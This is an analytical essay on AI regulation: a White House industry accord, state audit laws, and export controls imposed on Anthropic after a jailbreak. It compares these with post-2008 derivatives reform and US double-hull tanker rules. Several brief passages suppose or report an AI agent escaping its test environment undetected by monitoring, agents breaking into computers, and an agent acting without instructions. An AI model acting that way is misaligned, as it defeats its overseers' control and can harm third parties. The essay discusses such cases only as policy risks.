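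Suppose an auditor finds in March 2027 that a company's monitoring failed to notice an agent leaving its test environment. Under the accord, the board committee should learn of the failure and make sure the company fixes it, but the company does not have to tell anyone outside. If the same failure happened in 2028 and the company's framework had promised that monitoring, the Illinois auditor would have to report a material failure, though the public might still see only a redacted version of the report.

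### A way to avoid a law, or a first draft of one

A pledge like this can head off legislation by giving politicians something to cite in place of a law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed only that it "may make sense" over time to turn the steps into law. OpenAI had already cited earlier voluntary commitments in its 2024 letter against California's SB 1047.

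Everett and Gold reported that the Senate talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled on the morning of September 29, before the accord was signed, so the accord did not cause the deadlock. It also did not satisfy the senators who wanted a law. At the hearing the next day, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, warned that voluntary measures could not protect critical infrastructure, and Hawley continued to press for liability. In November, Lori Trahan outlined a stricter version of the FRONTIER Act. Some less committed legislators may have lost interest because of the accord, but they would be hard to identify.

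Others could also hold the companies to the pledge. The signatories committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required", so they can hardly tell legislators that outside audits are unnecessary or impossible. Bores used the same argument for New York's RAISE Act when he said it would only make developers keep their promises. Schimmelfennig's theory predicts that the companies will now accept audits in principle and argue about the details, such as who counts as independent and what the public may see.

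State law could already make parts of the accord enforceable. If a company writes the accord's controls into its published framework, California's SB 53 would require it to follow them. A company that falsely claims to have the controls in place might also breach the law's ban on misleading statements. A cautious company can avoid the requirement to follow the controls by keeping the accord out of its framework.

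Earlier pledges had mixed results. President Biden secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, which his administration presented as interim measures before formal regulation, according to Longterm Wiki. An executive order later that year required companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it in 2025 and Congress did not replace it.

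The record on safety frameworks is somewhat better. The largest developers have published them and made them more detailed as legal deadlines approached. This suggests that companies often keep promises to publish, and do so more thoroughly when a law will soon require it. Promises to restrain themselves when that is expensive are harder to keep.

On the evidence so far, the accord helps legislators who want audits more than it hurts them, because it weakens the companies' best objection. It does little to improve safety unless the companies publish what their auditors find. The signatories' response to the next state bill with an audit requirement, possibly Utah's, will show whether they support writing their White House promises into law.

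### Using powers the government already has

Although the administration preferred self-policing, it had intervened forcefully against Anthropic in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* describes how Amazon flagged a jailbreak, a weakness that lets users get around a model's safeguards. The administration then imposed export controls that cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. No state frontier law gives officials the power to restrict access to a model in this way.

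By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both negotiated with federal agencies before releasing their latest models widely. The White House insisted that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release, and its system for reviewing models was officially voluntary. But a company that had just seen a rival lose foreign users had a strong reason to cooperate. Altman called the process "very productive".

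This shows that the government can overcome a company's resistance without a new statute when it controls something the company needs. Anthropic needed the government's permission to serve foreign customers, which gave the government structural power. Moving its headquarters to another state would not have freed Anthropic from export controls, which generally follow American technology abroad as well, and lobbying Congress would not have brought quick relief.

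Moving quickly left the rules unclear. The government and the industry had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be before officials intervene. A source told Axios that such a standard might have made the export controls unnecessary. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" in the White House's vetting process. Several agencies took part and sometimes disagreed, so developers could not easily tell what they had to do.

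Export controls are also a poor fit for many safety problems. They restrict foreigners' access, but an American can exploit the same jailbreak, and an agent that escapes from a test can do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it.

Officials can also use discretion for purposes other than safety. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) links the government's treatment of Anthropic to the company's refusal to remove protections from its technology. Axios gives a different account, and both motives may have played a part. When officials act case by case, outsiders have trouble telling a safety decision from a punishment. A statute with published criteria would at least have let Anthropic compare its treatment with the rule.

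A shortage of expertise makes these judgments harder. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates models, had a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the center needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan. Because Trump had revoked Biden's order, which covered jailbreaks, his officials had to deal with the problem without an established reporting system.

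After the accord, the administration created more bodies to coordinate its existing powers. Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due about February 1, 2027. The Justice Department announced a task force on November 5 to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Federal hacking laws generally require proof of what a person knew or intended, which would be difficult to establish against a developer whose agent acted without instructions. Hawley's bill would address part of that problem.

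The Justice Department's task force, which could prosecute developers for their agents' actions, may also sue states over laws meant to prevent those actions. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the new task force will take over the work of the AI task force announced in January, apparently the one that Trump's December 2025 order created to sue states over their AI laws. The new task force will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

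## Derivatives dealers and oil tankers, two earlier industries of few mobile firms

The AI laws are too new to show whether companies will move to escape them, but two older industries have longer records. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments imposed new rules on the banks that dominate derivatives trading, and American banks shifted much of that business abroad. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, the United States required double hulls on tankers calling at its ports, and tankers continued to call there.

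### A few banks in two cities

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. In "over-the-counter" trading, two parties agree on the contract directly instead of using an exchange.

The most important kind of derivative is the interest rate swap, in which one side pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays a variable one. *Governing the World's Biggest Market* (Helleiner, Pagliari and Spagna, 2018) puts the face value of all private derivatives at $684 trillion at the end of 2008, about ten times the world's yearly output. The parties owe each other far less, because the face value is only the amount on which they calculate payments.

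A small group of banks, known as dealers, is party to most of these contracts. Levinson (2015), in *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation*, reported that 16 banks dominated swap dealing worldwide and that the business was worth $40 billion to $60 billion a year to them. Five of them (Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley) held 92 per cent of the American market.

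*Gamblers and Merchants* (Hebert, 2021) reports that about two-thirds of the world's trades take place in London or New York. A bank that disliked the rules in one city could therefore take its business to the other. Before 2008, American and British officials each feared that strict rules would send business to the other country, and in 2000 Congress barred regulation of derivatives altogether.

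The crisis showed the harm this policy could do. The American insurer AIG nearly collapsed because of trades made by its London office. Its rescue cost $182 billion, and voters who had never heard of derivatives learned that public money was covering the losses on them.

### A promise with a date

In September 2009, G20 leaders meeting in Pittsburgh promised that dealers would report every private derivatives trade to a central registry. They also promised that by the end of 2012 standardised contracts would go through clearing houses and, where appropriate, trade on exchanges or electronic platforms.

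A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and guarantees payment to each. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $10 million, B owes Bank C the same amount, and C owes the same to A. If A fails, B loses $10 million and may be unable to pay C. With a clearing house, each bank owes the clearing house $10 million and is owed $10 million by it, so the debts cancel. The clearing house also collects margin, money that both sides set aside to cover losses.

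The United States passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, and the EU's equivalent, EMIR, came into force in August 2012. American officials had a commercial reason to press for the G20 promise. Helleiner and colleagues explain that, having decided to tighten the rules at home, the officials needed other countries to do the same so that American banks would not lose business.

No country fully met the 2012 deadline, but by 2020 nearly all G20 members had adopted similar rules, according to *Statement of Chairman Heath P. Tarbert in Support of Final Cross-Border Swap* (Tarbert, 2020). The G20's promise named specific measures and a date. An international body, the Financial Stability Board, regularly reported which governments were late. Britain's promise of an AI bill had none of these features. The board couldn't punish anyone, though, and governments had their own reasons to act. Hebert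 describes how the Greek debt crisis of 2010 made the EU hurry.

The G20 also limited the clearing rule to standardised contracts, which exempted an estimated quarter of interest rate swaps and a third of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. One American regulator compared buying such protection on debts the buyer doesn't hold to insuring a neighbour's house and hoping it blows up, but the G20 ignored calls to ban the practice.

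### The clearing houses' new business

Clearing houses implemented this reform and gained from it, because governments had ordered other companies to use their services. The largest for interest rate swaps is SwapClear, part of the London clearing company LCH. LSEG, the exchange group that owns LCH, says SwapClear closed out the contracts of the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 without loss to its other members. Reformers therefore had a method that had already worked in a bank failure.

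SwapClear's business grew even before the American clearing rule took effect. Clearing for customers other than dealers rose 175 per cent in the year to April 2012 (LCH.Clearnet 2012, *Buy-Side Interest Rate Swap Clearing Surges Ahead Of Dodd-Frank Mandate*). SwapClear's income reached £24.5 million in the third quarter of 2013, up from £13 million a year earlier, according to Finance Magnates. It cleared contracts with a face value of more than $1.2 quadrillion in 2019 (Basar 2020, *LSEG Highlights Growth In Clearing*) and set another record in the first half of 2026 (Srinivasan 2026, *LCH SwapClear reports record clearing activity in H1 2026*). Some of this growth reflects a larger swap market and would have happened without the rule.

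These figures show that clearing houses profited from the reform, but not that they helped pass it. They probably mattered politically mainly because they existed and wanted the work, so dealers could not argue that nobody could carry out the rule.

The Bank of England had warned against giving the job to profit-seeking companies, which might be tempted to take too much risk as they competed for business. It argued for non-profit clearing houses owned by their users, but governments mostly ignored the advice. *Our Lessons Have Returned* (Murphy, 2020) reports that, as a result, dealers now have less exposure to each other and much more to a few clearing houses. Regulators then had to write further rules in case a clearing house failed.

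### How the banks got their trades out

The dealers could not stop Dodd-Frank, so they concentrated on limiting its reach abroad. While Congress was debating the bill, a Republican proposed an amendment to exempt banks' foreign operations. Gary Gensler, a former Goldman Sachs partner, chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main American swaps regulator. He offered a substitute that seemed to grant the exemption, but 17 of its words applied the rules to foreign activity with a "direct and significant" connection to American commerce. The sponsor backed off. In late 2010 the CFTC's staff announced that those words gave the agency authority over American banks' trades worldwide.

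Thirteen banks then hired a lawyer, Edward Rosen, to fight this reading. Between 2010 and 2013 the five largest American banks met the CFTC more than 300 times, and Goldman Sachs attended at least 160 of those meetings. The banks argued that foreign rivals would take their customers. They also benefited when a Democratic commissioner who had voted with Gensler stepped down and a more sympathetic one replaced him. Murphy notes that political attention faded after the main laws passed, while the detailed rules took years longer to write, which suited companies that prefer what Culpepper calls quiet politics.

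The CFTC's 2013 guidance covered a bank's foreign affiliate if the American parent guaranteed its swaps. Nearly all swaps carried such a guarantee at the time, so Gensler thought the guidance would cover almost all of them. But a footnote limited the rule to explicit guarantees. The banks deleted the guarantee from hundreds of thousands of contracts, and their London affiliates fell outside much of the American regulation.

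Moving swaps abroad was very different from moving a factory, because hardly anything physical had to move and the main difficulty was persuading clients to sign a new contract. In March 2012, Goldman Sachs asked clients for standing permission to transfer their swaps between its affiliates around the world, so a client could make a deal with Goldman's New York office in the morning and have the London office as its counterparty by the afternoon. Some clients didn't like losing the parent company's guarantee, but JPMorgan told one hedge fund to sign or find another bank.

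Bankers gave another explanation for the change. They said European trading platforms were refusing to admit American banks in order to stay out of the CFTC's reach, so a bank that kept the guarantee risked losing access to the market. That may well be true, and if it is, the rule's wide reach itself gave the banks a reason to escape it.

### How much business moved

Levinson's figures come from the dealers' trade association, ISDA. *Centralized trading, transparency and interest rate swap market liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2016) uses clearing records from LCH. *Unintended Consequences of the Global Derivatives Market Reform* (Gandré, Mariathasan and colleagues, 2024) finds that American banks shifted up to 60 per cent of their private derivatives business abroad. Their working paper (2021) uses the banks' filings with the Federal Reserve and shows that the highest figure is Citigroup's.

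| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American banks' monthly trading of euro swaps with other dealers (Levinson) | More than $1 trillion, January 2013 | $125 billion, August 2014 |
| Trades between American and foreign dealers, as a share of euro swap trading (Benos and colleagues) | 20% | 5% |
| Share of Citigroup's interest rate swaps held in foreign subsidiaries (Gandré and colleagues) | Close to zero, 2010 | More than 60%, 2015 |

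The first row overstates how much trading actually changed. American banks were trading as much as before, but their London affiliates now appeared in the data as European. By the end of 2015, the five banks' foreign subsidiaries held swaps with a combined face value of more than $45 trillion.

Swaps in dollars showed no similar shift. Americans dominate that market, and the trading rule covered any trade with an American on one side, so moving the trading abroad would have been impractical. Dealers therefore moved only their trading with customers who weren't subject to the rule. Benos and colleagues found that trading dollar swaps on open platforms made dealers compete harder and saved customers roughly $3 million to $6 million a day compared with euro swaps.

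Benos and colleagues think dealers moved the euro trades to protect their market power, because outside the American rules they could still choose whom to trade with and keep new competitors out. Their records cover only trades that went through a clearing house, so these dealers were avoiding the open-trading rule, not the clearing rule. Gandré and colleagues, who looked at the banks' whole swap business, found instead that the most expensive parts of the reform drove the move. Both explanations may be right, but for different trades.

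The industry denied that the move was dangerous. ISDA's *A decent weekend. Not much going on…* (2014) argued that the trades were still regulated in the countries where they took place, and that the main jurisdictions differed little on clearing, reporting and margin. But Gandré and colleagues scored 18 countries and the EU on each part of the reform and found large differences until 2015. They also found that business tended to go to places with weaker rules. They checked this result against foreign exchange swaps, which the reform did not fully cover.

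If a London affiliate suffered large losses, its American parent might still have to rescue it to protect the parent's reputation, even without a written guarantee. But the Federal Reserve supervises the banks' operations worldwide, which offers some protection that did not exist at AIG.

### The regulators' response

The CFTC wrote to the five banks in July 2014 asking about the missing guarantees (Treasury & Risk (2014)). Nearly two years later, it adopted a rule applying American margin requirements, or comparable foreign ones, to foreign subsidiaries that deal in swaps, even without a parent guarantee (Massad (2016), in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad on the Cross-Border Application*). In October 2016 the commission proposed going further and counting all of such a subsidiary's dealing when deciding whether it had to register (Massad (2016), in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad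 on Proposed Rule*).

Under President Trump the commission changed course. Its final rule of July 2020 covers large foreign subsidiaries without a guarantee but exempts any whose parent group the Federal Reserve supervises, including those of the five banks that had moved the trades. Tarbert, then chair of the CFTC, argued that the Federal Reserve already watched these banks and that other countries now had similar rules. Banks were not the only source of pressure, since finance ministers from Britain, France and Japan had complained about the American approach as early as 2012. The rule passed by three votes to two, and one of the dissenters wrote that it "opens a gaping hole in the federal regulatory structure", as Skadden (2020) reports.

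By then other countries had achieved much of what the CFTC wanted by adopting the G20 rules, which left the banks with less to gain from booking trades abroad. Europe introduced its own open-trading rule in January 2018. Benos and colleagues had predicted on VoxEU that matching rules would reduce or end the split between markets, but the banks' filings show only a slight return of business to the United States by 2019. Gandré and colleagues conclude that the United States permanently lost some business by acting first.

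### A rule enforced at the port

Tankers look even more mobile than swaps. An owner can register a ship in Liberia or Panama, hire a crew elsewhere and send the ship to any ocean, so a rule that binds ships by their country of registration is easy to avoid. At an international conference in 1973, the United States asked other governments to require double bottoms on tankers, and they refused.

On March 24, 1989, the Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been arguing over oil spill bills for some 15 years, much of it about whether federal law should override stricter state liability laws. The spill ended the deadlock, and both chambers passed the Oil Pollution Act with no votes against it. President George H. W. Bush signed it in August 1990. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window well, because the bills were ready before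 the accident.

The act is a market-access rule. It requires tankers trading to American ports, whatever flag they fly, to have a double hull, which puts a second layer of steel between the cargo and the sea. New ships had to comply almost at once, but the act made two large concessions with fixed end dates. Owners of existing ships had deadlines between 1995 and 2015, depending on the ship's age and size. Single-hulled ships could also keep unloading at a deepwater port off Louisiana, or into smaller vessels in certain offshore areas, until 2015.

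Shipowners objected more to the act's liability rules than to the double hulls it required. For large tankers, the act raised the usual limit on liability from $150 to $1,200 for each ton of the ship's size. The owner of a 100,000-ton tanker would be liable for up to $120 million instead of $15 million, and for more after gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules. States could also impose unlimited liability. Exxon had spent about $2 billion on cleaning up in Alaska, so shipowners had reason to fear a ruinous bill.

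Royal Dutch Shell announced in June 1990 that its own tankers would stop carrying crude oil to most American ports, and some other owners threatened to stay away too. This went further than anything AI developers have said about a state law. But Shell could still supply its American customers by hiring other companies' ships, which moved the legal risk to those ships' owners without making the voyages safer. Any owner who left gave up part of the world's largest oil market to a competitor, and American crude imports rose from about 5.9 million barrels a day in 1990 to 9.1 million in 2000.

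The industry had more success against the states. Intertanko, an association of independent tanker owners, sued over Washington State's rules on crew training and ship operation. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down several of the rules because federal law overrode them, but the states kept their power over liability.

### The insurers who refused

The tanker business had hundreds of owners, but a few mutual insurers, known as P&I clubs, covered about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going ships. The act required every tanker to carry proof, backed by an insurer or other guarantor, that somebody could pay for a spill, and the clubs refused to provide it.

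The clubs objected because they feared they would end up paying claims that their policies excluded. Under their normal terms, a club reimbursed a shipowner who had already paid a claim. The new guarantee let the victims of a spill sue the guarantor directly, and it removed most of the guarantor's usual defences. Without the clubs' guarantees, even a ship with two hulls could have no right to enter the port.

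The Coast Guard set a deadline of December 28, 1994 for tankers. Shipowners warned that oil deliveries would stop, and for a time it was unclear who would provide the guarantees. Then two new Bermuda companies, Shoreline Mutual and SIGCo, began selling them, while some large owners used their own assets as proof. The deadline passed without a break in supply.

The clubs went on insuring the cost of spills, so the newcomers sold only the guarantee and expected the clubs' cover to pay most claims. That made the gap much easier to fill. The government had created this market simply by keeping its deadline. Owners paid an extra premium, and the newcomers took business that the established insurers hadn't wanted.

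### From one country's rule to the world's

The International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, adopted its own rule in March 1992, 19 months after the American law. The rule required double hulls or an equivalent design on new tankers ordered from July 1993, and made owners convert or retire old tankers at a certain age. The United States did not accept the alternative designs, so an owner who wanted to use American ports still had to build a double hull.

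For new ships, this was Vogel's California effect. A tanker lasts 25 years or more and may change routes many times, so few owners would order one that could never call at an American port. But owners of old ships could send them elsewhere. After the single-hulled Erika sank off France in 1999, the European Commission warned that tankers shut out of the United States would end up in European waters. Another single-hulled ship, the Prestige, sank off Spain in 2002. Governments then brought most of the final phase-out dates forward to 2010.

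Large tanker spills are now rare, but they had been declining since the 1970s, and better navigation and the higher liability also helped. A double hull works best in a grounding or a slow collision. It would probably have reduced the Exxon Valdez spill without preventing it.

### What carries over to AI developers

Tankers stayed because the rule applied in ports they had to enter, while swaps left because much of the rule depended on contract wording that banks could delete. The American state laws and the EU's AI Act are closer to the tanker rule, since they apply where a model is available to users. But the Coast Guard can turn a ship away from a port, whereas a developer can serve a model from another continent. A regulator would have to act against the developer's local office, its payments, or the app stores and cloud companies that carry its product. That should work against OpenAI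 or Google, but it would do little against a foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no staff or revenue in the country.

A laboratory can't move overnight as the banks did either, because it needs its researchers, chips and electricity. Its legal structure is easier to change. A developer could have a foreign affiliate train a model in a rented data centre and use it only internally, while most of its staff stayed in California. The developer would still exceed the state laws' revenue threshold, which includes affiliates' revenue, but the laws are less clear about who is responsible for a model that an affiliate built abroad and never released. Paech recommends rules that follow economic substance instead of legal form, and the deleted guarantees are a good reason to adopt them.

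A country's own rules also protect it less from AI than from oil spills. A double hull protects the coast of the country that requires it, even if no other country does. AI agents can break into computers anywhere, so a state that regulates its own developers well is still exposed to everyone else's. AI is more like derivatives in this respect, because losses in London could fall on US taxpayers. International rules therefore matter more for AI than they did for tankers, and they may be harder to agree on. Paech points out that financial regulators at least shared the goal of stability, while governments disagree about what they want from digital regulation.

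Both older reforms used methods that people already understood. Shipyards knew how to build double hulls and inspectors could check for them, and clearing houses had already handled the failure of Lehman. Nobody has a comparably proven way to make a frontier model safe. The tanker insurers' refusal to act as guarantors may also be a poor guide to what would happen if AI auditors refused to work, because a new guarantor mainly needed capital, while an auditor needs expertise that few people have. Congress could give tanker owners up to 25 years to replace their ships because the ships changed slowly. A similar delay for AI would outlast every model now in use.
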